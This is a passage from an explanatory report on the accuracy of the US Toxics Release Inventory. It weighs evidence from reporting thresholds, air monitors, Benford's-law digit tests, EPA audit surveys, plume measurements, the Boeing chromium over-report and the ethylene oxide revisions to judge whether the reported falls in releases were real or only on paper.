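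Two-thirds of the cases had no answer, so Snyder predicted the reason for them from the facilities that did answer. Among those, facilities closer to the threshold and those with smaller releases were more likely to have fallen below it. On this basis, she classed 72% of the unanswered cases as below the threshold.

Nobody knows what these facilities released afterwards, so Snyder compared three assumptions. The usual one, which anyone who adds up the public data makes without noticing, is that they released nothing. The most pessimistic is that they went on releasing the last amount they had reported, every year, forever. In between, she assumed that their releases declined at the average rate for facilities that kept reporting, about 5% a year for total releases and 20% for on-site releases. The estimated fall in Massachusetts depends heavily on the choice:

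| | Zero after dropping out | Declining | Never declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total releases, 1991–1999 | 54% | 36% | 31% |
| On-site releases, 1990–1999 | 76% | 68% | 43% |

In the pessimistic case, the threshold accounts for 23 of the 54 percentage points by which total releases appeared to fall, or about 43% of the reported reduction. The gap widens over time because each year's missing releases add to those from earlier years.

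This estimate depends a lot on the predicted reasons. When Snyder required a predicted probability of 75% instead of 50% before counting a facility as below the threshold, the maximum share fell from 43% to 24%. When she used only facilities that had given the reason themselves, it fell to 15%. The 15% figure is probably too low, since it leaves out any facilities that were below the threshold but skipped the question.

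The pessimistic case almost certainly goes too far for some facilities. The reports that facilities stopped filing had last shown average releases of about 17,000 pounds, and a plant that handles less than 10,000 pounds of a chemical in a year can't keep releasing 17,000. Snyder does have some evidence that releases held up. In 287 observations, a facility dropped below the threshold and later resumed reporting, with releases on average 796 pounds higher than when it stopped. But these facilities had increased their use of the chemical to go back above the threshold, so they may not be representative of those that stayed below.

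The size of the fall also depends on the starting year. Measured from 1990, reported total releases fell by 37%, or by 0.6% under the pessimistic assumption. Reported off-site releases had jumped between 1990 and 1991, the first two years of the state program. Snyder considers 1991 the more sensible starting year, but someone who wanted to show no improvement could choose 1990.

Snyder's three scenarios are all based only on the reports. At the workshop, Tom Beierle of the research institute Resources for the Future said he thought a true worst case should also include chemicals that facilities were already using below the threshold in the first year. He also pointed out that the Massachusetts program was meant to get companies to use less of these chemicals, which reduces the risk of accidents in transport and at the plant. A company that dropped below the threshold may have been doing what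 the state had asked, whatever the effect on its reported releases.

Snyder declined to extrapolate her results to the whole country. Massachusetts facilities released about 23,000 pounds on average, compared with 166,000 elsewhere, so the Massachusetts facilities may well have been closer to the thresholds. But she does report one national test, in which EPA lowered the threshold for lead to 100 pounds for 2001. The number of facilities reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444, and reported releases rose from 374 million to 443 million pounds.

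About half of the increase, 33.5 million pounds, came from facilities that hadn't reported lead the year before. These facilities made up more than three-quarters of those now reporting, but their releases equaled only 9% of the earlier total. For lead, at least, the old threshold had excluded thousands of facilities but a fairly small share of the pounds. Solvents could be different, because far more small businesses release them and no giant mines dominate the total.

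Thresholds do more damage to comparisons between facilities. Snyder divided the Massachusetts facilities into four groups by their releases and found that up to 45% were in the wrong group once she added the missing pounds. The figure was still 25% when she used only the facilities that had given a reason. The cleanest group was the least reliable, with up to two-thirds of its facilities misplaced. She suggested that EPA add the Massachusetts question to the federal form, or lower or abolish the thresholds, but Dombrowski answered that "that's not going to happen".

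### Were the reductions largely on paper?

*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* goes much further than any of these studies. It claims that the reductions in releases were "largely the result of 'paper changes'" and that the studies on the question agree, but it cites only another law review article for this, Volokh's *The Pitfalls of the Environmental Right-to-Know* (2002). Its footnote lists three kinds of paper change: redefining processes so that facilities no longer have to report them, shifting releases to other companies, and using new estimation methods. It doesn't say how much of the national fall came from any of them.

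Madhu Khanna and two colleagues concluded in 1998 that the inventory had led firms to "reduce on-site releases and increase off-site transfers" without generating less waste. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* presents this as evidence that firms were manipulating reporting requirements. But a plant that trucks away solvent it used to send up the chimney has physically reduced its on-site releases. Whether the environment benefits depends on where the solvent goes, since an incinerator can destroy it and a landfill can't.

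The article also quotes a 2004 study by Don Grant and Andrew Jones, who concluded that right-to-know programs had "probably never had any net impact" on manufacturers' environmental performance. Their conclusion concerns what caused the reductions. A factory that installed a filter because the Clean Air Act required it would have made a real reduction, even if publishing the data played no part.

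The article's sources don't establish that the fall was mostly on paper. The most direct evidence is the finding that half of the reductions in waste from 1991 to 1994 were on paper, and the Massachusetts estimate that thresholds explain at most 43% of the fall from 1991 to 1999. Snyder corrected only for thresholds and otherwise accepted the reported figures, so combining the two estimates could bring the share above half. But they cover different places, years and quantities, and the threshold estimate is an upper bound. Paper changes seem more likely to explain a substantial part of the fall in releases but less than half, though the evidence is too thin to be confident.

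The share of the fall that was on paper may well have been higher in the earliest years. Most of the fall came before 1994, and federal auditors considered the data inaccurate in 1991, when companies were still learning how to estimate their releases. These years also have the least evidence. The Massachusetts data begin in 1990 and the waste study in 1991, so only the environmental groups' surveys cover the years before 1990.

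There is good evidence that some large reductions were real. Graham and Miller found that three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40% of the fall in surface water discharges since 1988. Together, the mills had cut their methanol discharges by more than 10 million pounds. One had closed, one was running below capacity because demand was weak, and one had installed pollution control equipment under a legal settlement with EPA. All three were discharging less methanol, although only the third had become a cleaner mill.

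*Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* reports that pulp and paper mills also cut their toxic air emissions by the deadline for an EPA rule, although by less than EPA had predicted. Oil refineries, drug manufacturers and wood furniture plants made little or no additional reduction in response to EPA's rules. This difference between industries is some evidence that the mills' reductions were real, but it is weaker evidence than a mill closure, because the mills had also changed how they estimated methanol.

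The waste figures are also consistent with real change. As manufacturers' releases fell between 1991 and 1999, the waste they treated rose by 24% and the waste they recycled rose by 12%, as one would expect if companies had started treating or recycling chemicals they had previously released. Relabelling could produce some of the same pattern, particularly for recycling. About 23% of manufacturing facilities also reported taking steps in 1999 to produce less waste, most often by changing their operating procedures or production processes.

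People outside a company occasionally noticed a change in its operations. Elizabeth David, a consultant who had interviewed 100 Wisconsin firms in the 1990s, told the 2004 workshop about a Green Bay steel company that had ranked very high on the inventory's list of polluters. The company switched from etching its steel with acid to grinding it. This dismayed the local sewage agency, which had been using the company's waste acid to remove phosphorus from its water.

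## What do outside measurements show?

All the estimates of how much of the reported decline happened only on paper are based on the forms or on what companies told researchers. Ambient monitors measure the concentration of a chemical in outdoor air, independently of what companies report. If factories really halved their emissions, the air near them should have become cleaner.

The air emissions that plants reported to the inventory fell by 48% during the 1990s. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked whether air measurements showed a matching improvement. For 12 chemicals, they compared readings from more than 5,000 EPA monitoring stations with the reports of plants within 50 kilometers (31 miles), according to Long, Stretesky and colleagues (2023), in *Validity and Self-Reported Data*. De Marchi and Hamilton found that large drops in reported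 emissions were "not always matched" by similar drops in the monitor readings. Long and colleagues add that the differences were most serious for lead and nitric acid.

This is one of the few studies to test the inventory itself against measurements of the air. How much the mismatch proves depends on what else was reaching the monitors. As a rough approximation:

monitor reading = background + (k₁ × E₁) + (k₂ × E₂) + …

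A monitor's reading combines emissions from many sources, each weighted by its distance from the monitor and how often the wind blows from it toward the monitor. Suppose the reporting plants account for 40% of a reading and everything else stays the same. If the plants cut their emissions by 48%, the reading falls by 0.40 × 48%, or 19%. Even if the plants reported accurately, their reports would therefore show a steeper fall than the monitors do, so a gap is evidence of misreporting only if it is larger than the other sources can explain. A circle with a radius of 50 kilometers covers about 3,000 square miles, enough to hold a large city and all its traffic.

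Emissions from other sources can also hide a false report. EPA's *Air Toxics*, a chapter on monitoring trends, reports that average benzene concentrations fell by 40% from 1994 to 1999. Most benzene comes from vehicles, so a refinery could have falsely reported a 40% cut, and its report would still have appeared to match the monitoring data.

Lead was one of the two chemicals with the most serious differences, but its monitored concentrations still fell by 47% over the same five years. Some of that fall may have come from the end of leaded gasoline for cars, which the US banned from 1996. Nitric acid is less suited to this kind of comparison because much of the nitric acid in outdoor air forms there, from nitrogen oxides that vehicles and power plants emit. A chemical plant's report can therefore be accurate without matching the local trend.

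### One plant and one monitor

Checking a single plant's figure with a monitor is even harder. A monitor east of the plant picks up the plant's emissions mostly when the wind blows from the west. Many monitors for toxic chemicals take a 24-hour sample only every sixth day, so they can easily miss a large leak that lasts an afternoon. Gas from a tall stack may also pass over the monitor and reach the ground miles away.

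Detection limits can distort records of low concentrations. Suppose an instrument can't detect less than 0.2 units of a chemical, and the analyst follows the common practice of entering half the limit, 0.1, whenever the chemical isn't detected. If the true concentration falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and then to 0.05, the recorded values are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. These values overstate the first fall and don't show the second.

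To convert a measured concentration to pounds per year, a researcher needs a model of how the wind spreads the chemical, and such a model can easily be off by a factor of two. A researcher using a nearby monitor probably couldn't tell whether the invented paint factory had released 1,500 or 2,500 pounds of solvent. Monitors are much more useful for finding large errors, or errors that many plants share.

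### The first-digit test

De Marchi and Hamilton also tested the reported numbers for a pattern called Benford's law. In many large collections of numbers, the share that begin with the digit d is close to:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

In data that follow Benford's law, about 30.1% of the numbers begin with 1, 17.6% with 2, and 4.6% with 9. Someone who invents numbers is likely to start too many of them with high digits, so auditors use the law to look for fraud.

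The pattern is easiest to explain with a quantity that grows steadily. At 10% a year, it takes 7.3 years to grow from 1,000 to 2,000, but only 1.1 years to grow from 9,000 to 10,000. Growing from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 24.2 years in total, so the quantity begins with a 1 for 30.1% of that time.

*The Effective Use of Benford's Law to Assist in Detecting Fraud* (Irwin, 2015), a faculty newsletter article by an accounting professor, summarizes the mathematics of Benford's law. Numbers tend to follow the law when they are the product of many other numbers, as releases often are (hours of operation times flow times concentration). Any universal law of first digits must also hold when the units change, and Benford's is the only one that does. The law works badly for quantities that stay within a narrow range. For example, nearly all genuine adult heights in centimeters begin with a 1.

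Some honest data don't follow Benford's law, so de Marchi and Hamilton used monitored concentrations as a benchmark. If the first digits of a chemical's monitored concentrations became steadily rarer from 1 to 9, they expected the first digits of its reported emissions to follow a similar pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates of their emissions of these two heavily regulated chemicals.

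But facilities can produce strange first digits in several ways while following the reporting rules. The table shows how the first digits of numbers that follow Benford's law exactly would change if every facility rounded to one significant figure, or if a random fifth of the numbers appeared as 250 because facilities used the range code for 11 to 499 pounds.

| First digit | Benford's law | Rounded to one figure | One-fifth entered as 250 |
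|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 19.8% | 24.1% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 22.2% | 34.1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14.6% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 8.7% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| 7 | 5.8% | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 4.8% | 3.7% |

In both cases 2 becomes the most common first digit, so the data would fail the test. Rounding to two figures, as EPA asks, lowers the share of 1s only slightly, from 30.1% to 29.2%. But an engineer who thinks an estimate is only good to one figure may well write 2,000 instead of 1,600.

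Repeated estimates are another problem. A plant that reports 5,000 pounds every year for ten years adds ten leading 5s to the data, though it may have made the estimate only once. A standard significance test will treat all ten as independent evidence. With a few hundred plants reporting a chemical, a handful of plants that repeat their estimates can distort the pattern.

The monitor benchmark doesn't solve this, because range codes and numbers copied from last year appear only in the reports. It guards, imperfectly, against a different mistake, which is applying Benford's law to a chemical whose emissions wouldn't follow it. If every plant in a group emitted exactly 5,000 pounds a year, every honest report would begin with a 5. The concentrations at a monitor could still follow the law quite well, because changing winds would multiply the emissions by widely varying amounts before they got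 there.

The better argument for de Marchi and Hamilton's conclusion is that the same rounding rules and range codes applied to the other chemicals they studied, and they didn't draw the same conclusion about those. Range codes or repeated figures could be an innocent explanation only if they were more common for lead and nitric acid, which could be true if many of the plants released less than 1,000 pounds. The digit test is decent evidence that many reports for these two chemicals were crude, but it doesn't show how wrong they were or whether they were too high or too low.

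### Later digit tests

Benford's law holds whatever units the figures are in, so a test based on it can't detect an error that multiplies every figure by the same amount. If every plant in the country reported exactly half its true emissions, the first digits would fit the law as well as before. Thousands of facilities use the same published emission factors, so the most important kind of error in the inventory is probably a factor that is too low for a whole industry, which the digit test can barely detect.

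*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) goes too far in treating a passed Benford's law test as validation. Its dataset covered total releases at 7,684 facilities in areas with declared flood disasters. The share of each first digit differed from the share Benford's law predicts by only about a third of a percentage point on average, which the paper takes as a sign that there is no widespread error or manipulation. The paper also gives z-statistics above 2.77 as a reason to accept that the data fit the law, when a value that high would normally be a reason to reject it.

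The 2024 result doesn't contradict the 2006 one, because adding up all of a facility's chemicals and its releases to air, water and land would hide a problem with lead or nitric acid. Long and colleagues want researchers to run a digit test before any other analysis of self-reported data. That seems a reasonable way to find data that need a closer look, but passing the test gives little reassurance that the data are accurate.

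Irwin got a more mixed result for releases to water in South Carolina from 1987 to 2012. The 7,390 nonzero figures followed Benford's law closely, except that too many began with 1. A chi-square test of the total mismatch across all nine possible first digits gave 51.1, and anything above 15.5 is significant at the usual 5% level. Irwin suggests that facilities may have reported, say, 19,999 pounds instead of 20,000, and recommends looking more closely at the reporting thresholds.

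The thresholds are an unlikely explanation, because they don't depend on the size of the release. Rounding to whole pounds could explain some of the extra 1s, since releases of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 pounds all become 1. The figures also came from only 496 sites, with about 15 figures per site. In the extreme case where each site filed the same figure 15 times, the chi-square value should be divided by 15, which gives 3.4, far from significant. The correct value is presumably between 3.4 and the undivided value.

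In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used digit tests to compare lead reports before and after EPA (2001) lowered the reporting threshold for most lead. They concluded that the reports had become significantly more accurate, which surprised them because the chance of an audit and the expected penalties for misreporting had apparently gone down. They suggest that the new rule made companies invest in better record-keeping, and that growing public awareness of the risks of lead may have helped.

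They may be right, but the rule also changed the numbers in ways that don't depend on better estimates. It barred facilities from using range codes for lead, which alone would remove many artificial 250s. It also brought in thousands of new facilities, and reports from a wider mix of facilities usually follow Benford's law more closely.

### Recalculating the figures

EPA has occasionally sent surveyors into plants to redo the calculations. They audited 156 facilities for the first reporting year, 1987, and found that the facilities had underestimated their releases by a net 2%, according to EPA's *Data Quality Program*. A survey of 90 plants in chemicals, petroleum refining and metal fabrication found that the plants' 1988 totals were about equal to those of EPA's contractor.

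The individual figures were much less accurate than the totals. More than three-quarters of the nonzero estimates for 1987 were within a factor of two of the surveyors' best estimate, but about 15% were wrong by a factor of ten or more. These errors largely canceled out in the totals. If two plants each release 1,000 pounds, and one reports 100 while the other reports 1,900, their combined total is correct, but people living beside the first plant see only a tenth of its actual release. The surveys therefore support using the inventory for national totals far more than for comparing two factories.

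The surveys also have a serious limitation, which EPA acknowledges, in that the surveyors took no measurements. They checked only how well each facility had used the available data and estimation methods. If the plant and the surveyor both used the same faulty emission factor, their estimates would have agreed and both been wrong. EPA thought at the time that estimates based on monitoring might be within 20% of the true value, while estimates of leaks and evaporation could be off by a factor of ten or even a hundred, especially where a plant released only a small fraction of what it handled.

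EPA's *TRI Data Quality Reports* describes the surveys as voluntary and confidential, so facilities could also refuse to take part. Confidentiality probably made plant managers more candid, but the plants with the worst records were likely the least willing to accept a visit, so the true error rates may have been higher than the surveys found.

Later surveys, covering 1994 and 1995, looked at whether facilities had reported the right chemicals in the first place. Facilities made the correct decision for over 90% of the listed chemicals they used, and the errors were about evenly split between missing forms and unnecessary ones, according to *Threshold Determinations*, a section of EPA's report on those surveys. Most of the correct decisions were decisions not to report, though, and many of those were easy. It is more informative to ask how many of the required forms were missing:

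| Industry and year | Required and filed | Required but missing | Share of required forms missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing, 1987 | 34% | 3% | 8% |
| Furniture, 1994 | 28% | 1% | 3% |
| Inorganic chemicals, 1994 | 43% | 8% | 16% |
| Paint, 1994 | 26% | 5% | 16% |
| Plastics, 1994 | 23% | 2% | 8% |
| Paper, 1995 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Organic chemicals, 1995 | 72% | 1% | 1% |

The middle columns are percentages of all the listed chemicals that surveyors found in use. The last column is calculated from the middle ones and is only approximate, because the surveyors found only about 18 missing forms in the two later years combined.

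Most of the mistakes that *Threshold Determinations* describes were mundane. A paint company reported its xylene but overlooked the ethylbenzene, which the safety sheet listed as 15% of the mixture. A consultant prepared forms for the same chemicals at a plastics plant every year without checking for changes, and missed toluene when the plant started using more of it. An organic chemical plant, by contrast, kept reporting xylene after its use fell below the threshold, for fear that stopping might trigger an audit. So some plants keep filing after they drop below the threshold, which would make the missing releases described in the previous section slightly smaller.

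### Checks against sewer measurements

Some of the best independent measurements come from sewage agencies, which require certain factories to test what they put down the drain. The Association of Metropolitan Sewerage Agencies compared such tests with inventory reports from selected factories in six areas, including Seattle, Pittsburgh and Orange County, California. Its report, *Improving Toxic Release Inventory Reporting Accuracy*, concluded that factories overstated these discharges more often than they understated them.

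The test results for chromium and copper fell within the ranges that the factories had reported, and those for two chemicals used in plastics were very close to the reported amounts. Most of the errors came from misunderstanding the form. One factory overstated its release of phosphoric acid by 10,000% because it counted acid it had sent away for treatment as released. Others reported acid as if it were pure when, for instance, the nitric acid they had bought was only 67% pure. One nitric acid report also left out the small amount that escaped into the air.

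The comparison covered few chemicals and relied on few samples. The report's summary says that one factory reported six times as much acetone as it discharged because it had treated a weekly discharge as a daily one. This conflicts with the appendix, which says that daily discharge at the measured rate would come to more than six times what the factory reported. For chloroprene, a factory's figure was six times what the measurement implied, but the measurement was a single sample taken on one day of the year.

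AMSA also had an interest in the result. Environmental groups had been using the inventory to publicize how much toxic waste factories sent through city sewage plants, and the association wanted EPA to stop counting most of those transfers as releases. The errors it found are believable, and factories would have had no reason to make many of them on purpose. But its conclusion about overstatement is of little use for judging reports of emissions from smokestacks and leaking valves.

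### Measuring plumes

Researchers have found the largest discrepancies by measuring the air directly downwind of petrochemical plants. During the Texas Air Quality Study in 2000, they flew instruments through the plumes from plants around Houston. In a 2003 paper on these flights, Thomas Ryerson and colleagues found that reported emissions of ethylene and propylene were far too low to explain what was in the plumes, in many cases by a factor of ten or more.

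The researchers used ratios to avoid much of the trouble with wind. Large plants often measure the nitrogen oxides in their stacks continuously, so those emissions are fairly well known. Wind dilutes all the gases in a plume by about the same amount. Suppose a plant emits 100 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour and reports 10 pounds of ethylene. If an aircraft finds equal weights of the two gases in the plume, the plant must be emitting about 100 pounds of ethylene an hour, however much the plume has spread out. The method assumes that both gases come from the same place and that neither has had much time to react.

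In 2006 a Swedish team led by Johan Mellqvist used a different method in the same region. They drove under the plumes with an instrument that pointed at the sun and measured how much of its infrared light the gases absorbed, which gave the total amount of gas above each stretch of road. They added up these amounts across the width of the plume and multiplied by the wind speed to get the emissions in pounds per hour. The team again found around ten times the reported amounts of ethylene and propylene. An error in the wind speed causes a proportional error in the result, but the speed they used would have to be about ten times too high to explain the gap.

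Both teams compared their measurements with Texas's own emissions inventory, which is separate from the Toxics Release Inventory. Ethylene and propylene are also on the federal list, and a plant has little reason to calculate them differently for each inventory, so the federal figures were quite possibly wrong for the same reason. But the measurements covered only certain hours on certain days, so a plant that happened to be burning off waste gas when the aircraft flew past would have shown higher emissions than its yearly average.

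In 2004 the Environmental Integrity Project and a Houston clean-air group applied the Texas findings to the federal inventory. They estimated that actual emissions of some carcinogens, including benzene and butadiene, were four to five times the reported level. They did not measure those emissions. They assumed that plants had underestimated benzene for much the same reasons as ethylene, and that plants in other states resembled those in Houston. The first assumption is plausible for leaks, since a leaking valve loses whatever is in the pipe. The second is harder to judge, and the estimate shouldn't be used as a correction factor for any particular plant.

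More sensitive instruments can now measure much smaller concentrations from a moving vehicle. In February 2023, Ellis Robinson and colleagues drove through the industrial corridor of southeastern Louisiana measuring ethylene oxide, which chemical plants there produce. They estimated average concentrations for 13 census tracts, and all 13 were higher than EPA's estimates. They detected some plumes more than 10 kilometers from the nearest known source.

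EPA's estimates for those tracts come from a model of how emissions spread. The model's main input is the National Emissions Inventory, another EPA database, which relies heavily on figures from states and fills some gaps with data from the Toxics Release Inventory. A measured concentration above the model's could mean that plants emitted more than they reported, that the model overestimated how much the gas dispersed, that it left out some sources or background, or that February 2023 differed from the earlier year EPA modeled. Because the measurements were higher in all 13 tracts, underreporting is a plausible explanation, but a month of mobile measurements can't show which plant's Form R was wrong.

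## Are the errors deliberate?

A reported release can be far too low even if nobody lied. The people at the facility may have been unaware that they had to report, made a mistake, or picked the lower of two defensible estimates. These can look the same as fraud on Form R, because the form gives a number and a method code but not the calculation or the reason for choosing it.

The invented paint factory could go wrong in any of these ways. If nobody there has heard of the inventory, it files nothing. If an engineer misreads a waste invoice, its figure is accidentally too high or too low. If the manager calculates 1,500 pounds from the mass balance and 2,500 from the emission factor, then reports 1,500 because it looks better, that is probably lawful, as long as the factory has no reason to think the higher figure is more accurate. But if a contractor's test has found 4,000 pounds leaving the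 main vent and the manager still signs a form for 1,500, the report is false.

| Explanation | Usual effect on the data | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the duty | No report | The company has no specialist staff and files readily once someone tells it to |
| Honest miscalculation | Errors in both directions | The worksheet contains the mistake, and other plants make it when it does them no good |
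| Lawful choice of the lower estimate | Figures mostly too low | The company changes its method when the figure starts to attract attention |
| Falsehood | Figures mostly too low | The company had measurements or records that contradict its figure |

The direction of the errors is by itself weak evidence that they are deliberate. Someone who forgets a source of emissions will always report too little, and a published emission factor that is too low lowers the estimate for every plant that uses it. EPA required 20 industrial facilities to temporarily monitor the air around their perimeters, and it had the results in 2023. ProPublica (2025) compiled them and found that actual emissions were higher than the estimates in virtually every case. A chemical plant in Louisiana recorded levels of one toxic chemical 156 times higher than estimated.

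If errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, even 19 out of 20 plants would come out too low only about once in 50,000 tries. So chance can't explain the result, although EPA may have picked plants it already suspected. But the rules let companies use estimation methods that EPA conceded were often unreliable, so all of these plants could have followed the rules and still been wrong. To show that a company lied, someone would need its worksheets, test results or emails, which outsiders rarely see.

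### Boeing's chromium

The best-documented error in the inventory made a company look much worse than it was. Boeing's plant in Portland, Oregon, which makes metal parts for airliners, reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds to the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016, 5,556 pounds in 2017, and about as much in each of the next two years. Because the plant makes aircraft parts, EPA assumed that a fifth of the chromium was hexavalent, the carcinogenic form. Under that assumption, the plant had given Portland some of the most dangerous air in the country, with several elementary schools downwind.

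ProPublica came across the figures while mapping cancer risks from industrial air pollution. None of the 39 people its reporter interviewed, including workers at the plant, had heard of any increase, and thousands of pages of permits, pollution studies and safety complaints contained no evidence of one. An old EPA survey had found that chrome plating shops emitted about a pound of chromium a year on average. Boeing had told Oregon's environmental agency that the plant released 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium in 2016, while EPA's records listed 1,166.76 pounds for 2017, about 2,200 times as much.

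Oregon makes facilities show how they calculated their emissions, so its files contained the plant's calculations, stack tests and safety data sheets. Five air quality scientists checked these for ProPublica and agreed with the lower figures. In 2016 Boeing began counting all the chromium-containing material it bought, without subtracting what stayed on the planes or was caught by its pollution controls. The paint factory would have made the same mistake if it had reported all 50,000 pounds of the solvent it bought.

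EPA had noticed the figures and contacted the plant, which said the data were accurate. EPA apparently took no further action, and the figures stood until the reporter asked about them. Boeing at first refused to discuss them on the record, but eventually confirmed that it had "over-reported chromium emissions" and said it would submit amended reports.

Boeing's error was almost certainly an honest miscalculation, since the company had nothing to gain from overstating its releases. The case is still worrying for anyone who relies on EPA's checks, because a large company with professional environmental staff confirmed a figure that was far too high. The error came to light only because the figure was so alarming. A plant that released 5,556 pounds and reported 164 wouldn't stand out on a map of cancer risks, and no reporter would have a reason to visit.

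### Asking 200 facilities

The Boeing case led ProPublica to check with the 200 facilities with the highest apparent cancer risk. Of the 109 that answered, 71% said their figures were correct and 29% found errors. Most of those with errors agreed to resubmit their forms, and some of the apparent hot spots shrank or disappeared.

Many of the errors were trivial. Companies said they had put a number in the wrong place, used the wrong calculation method, or, like Boeing, confused the amount they bought with the amount they released. One would expect these mistakes from people who fill in a form once a year and don't think anyone will read it.

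The 29% figure is uncertain even for this group of facilities. The rate would be 16% if none of the 91 that didn't answer had made an error, and 62% if all of them had. The confirmations are also weak evidence, since Boeing had confirmed its figures to EPA. ProPublica compared the federal data with state inventories but had no measurements of its own.

ProPublica had also told the companies that their emissions raised the estimated cancer risk nearby. This gave companies that had overstated their releases a strong reason to look for mistakes, and gave the others a reason not to. ProPublica acknowledges that some facilities may have lowered their estimates to avoid bad publicity. Three more contacted ProPublica after the map appeared, all to say they were revising their figures downward. The check is good evidence that careless errors are common among the plants that look most dangerous, but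 it can't show how many plants report too little or whether any do so on purpose.

### Plants that never filed

A factory that files nothing leaves no figure to question. Brehm and Hamilton (1996), in *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, asked whether facilities in Minnesota that broke the reporting rules in 1991 were ignorant of the law or evading it. Regulators only know about the violators they catch, and these may be quite unlike the rest. Brehm and Hamilton therefore used a method called detection-controlled estimation, which splits the chance of finding a violator into parts:

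P(caught) = P(covered by the law) × P(violates, if covered) × P(caught, if it violates)

In an invented example, 40 of 100 small plants break the rules and inspectors catch 10% of the violators, while 8 of 100 large plants break the rules and inspectors catch half. Inspectors catch four plants of each size, so the two groups look equally law-abiding in a simple count, even though small plants break the rules five times as often. The method tries to recover the true rates by using one set of facts about each facility to predict whether it violates and a different set to predict whether it gets caught.

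Brehm and Hamilton found that characteristics associated with ignorance of the inventory explained violations better than characteristics associated with evasion. The violators tended to be small facilities that released or shipped away small amounts. EPA's surveyors had found similar oversights at plants that did report, including the paint company that missed the ethylbenzene in its xylene.

It's hard to separate ignorance from evasion completely. The owner of a small plant is less likely to have heard of the law, but is probably also less likely to be caught, and so has more reason to take the risk. The results depend on having correctly classified each characteristic as a sign of one or the other. They also come from one state in the inventory's fifth year, when many companies were still learning the rules. Ignorance is a good explanation when a small workshop files nothing, but it doesn't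 easily explain why a big chemical plant that has filed every year since 1987 would report a tenth of the true amount.

### The ethylene oxide revisions

The most suspicious pattern in the inventory concerns ethylene oxide, which companies use to sterilize medical equipment and make other chemicals. In 2018 EPA published estimates of cancer risk for every census tract in the country, based on emissions data from individual plants and a new estimate of the gas's cancer risk that was 30 times higher than the old one. More than 100 tracts were above EPA's threshold of concern, mostly because of ethylene oxide. Release figures that had attracted little attention for years were now evidence that particular factories were raising their neighbors' risk of cancer.

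Companies then began to change the figures. According to The Intercept's *Trump EPA Invited Companies to Revise Pollution Records of a Potent Carcinogen* (2021), seven companies revised their past reports for 12 facilities, which removed almost 270,000 pounds of ethylene oxide from the public record. Three of the revisions for 2016 were:

| Plant | Pounds first reported | Pounds after revision | Reduction |
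|---|---|---|---|
| Vantage, Illinois | 11,547 | 1,126 | 90% |
| Union Carbide (owned by Dow), Louisiana | 35,858 | 13,883 | 61% |
| Sasol, Louisiana | 14,744 | 1,495 | 90% |

Vantage revised seven years of reports on a single day in October 2018 and removed more than 64,000 pounds from them. Residents found out by accident three months later, when the figures they had copied into a presentation for their neighbors no longer matched the database.

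The timing makes it unlikely that the companies would have made these revisions anyway. But a company that learns its rough estimate implies a serious cancer risk has a good reason to check it. Sasol said it tested some of its pollution controls in 2019 and found that it had been "significantly over-reporting" for several years. Sasol's explanation is the most convincing because it rests on a measurement, but a 2019 test is a good guide to 2015 emissions only if the equipment worked equally well in both years.

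Dow's explanation was vaguer. Its spokesperson told The Intercept that science and technology had improved and that Dow had corrected its past reports accordingly. But Wilma Subra, a consultant who works with people living near the Louisiana plant, recalled that when she asked Dow's representatives about the change, they said they had been mistaken.

EPA can penalize a company for what Trinity Consultants' *TRI Back Reporting* (2025) calls a "correction", but not for a "revision" based on information or procedures that were unavailable when it first reported. A company therefore has good reason to call a change a revision even if it is fixing an arithmetic mistake.

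EPA prompted some of the changes. Edwards Lifesciences, a medical device company, said an EPA regional office asked it in 2018 to revise its reports for a plant in Puerto Rico. The office thought the plant might have misapplied the definitions of stack and fugitive emissions and so reported too much. Eastman Chemical said EPA and two state agencies asked whether it had any updates to its estimates. An EPA official denied that the inventory's staff had asked any facility to revise its figures because of the new cancer estimate, and Sasol said nobody had told it to. The Intercept saw the requests as a favor to industry from an agency then run by former chemical executives. They could also have been ordinary data checks, at least for Edwards, where EPA had a specific question about the form.

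Some companies began reporting much lower emissions without revising their earlier reports. The plant with the country's largest ethylene oxide emissions, in Port Neches, Texas, reported 43% less for 2019 than for 2018, although its production fell by only 7%. Sterilization Services of Virginia reported a 54% reduction and attributed it to "more accurate Emissions calculations", which would make it a reduction only on paper.

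None of this proves that any company filed a figure it knew to be false. The pattern fits companies that left crude estimates alone until people began to care about them, then looked for reasons to lower them. Some of the new figures are probably better than the old ones. However, measurements in southeastern Louisiana in 2023 found more ethylene oxide than EPA's model predicted in all 13 census tracts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry as a whole had been reporting too much.

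Selective checking can also bias the data even when every correction is honest. Imagine ten plants that each release 10,000 pounds. Five report 15,000 and five report 5,000, so the total of 100,000 is correct. If only the plants that overstated their releases correct their figures, the total drops to 75,000, which is 25% too low.

### Do companies under pressure report less?

Researchers have looked for strategic reporting across much larger groups of companies. Several of the newer studies concern carbon emissions, which companies also estimate themselves. In *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?*, Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2025) found patterns "consistent with intentional underreporting" of companies' direct emissions after climate-related controversies, when a company has the most to gain from a low figure. But a company may also cut its emissions after bad press, so the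 finding depends on how well the study distinguishes real cuts from underreporting.

Companies often correct their carbon figures upward, the opposite of what happened with ethylene oxide. *Widespread Revisions of Self-Reported Emissions by Major U.S. Corporations* reports that public companies later revised 59% of their emissions figures. They had understated emissions more often than overstated them, and the understatements totaled more than twice the overstatements. The study covered 724 companies from the S&P 500 between 2010 and 2024, according to Harvey's *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions* (2025).

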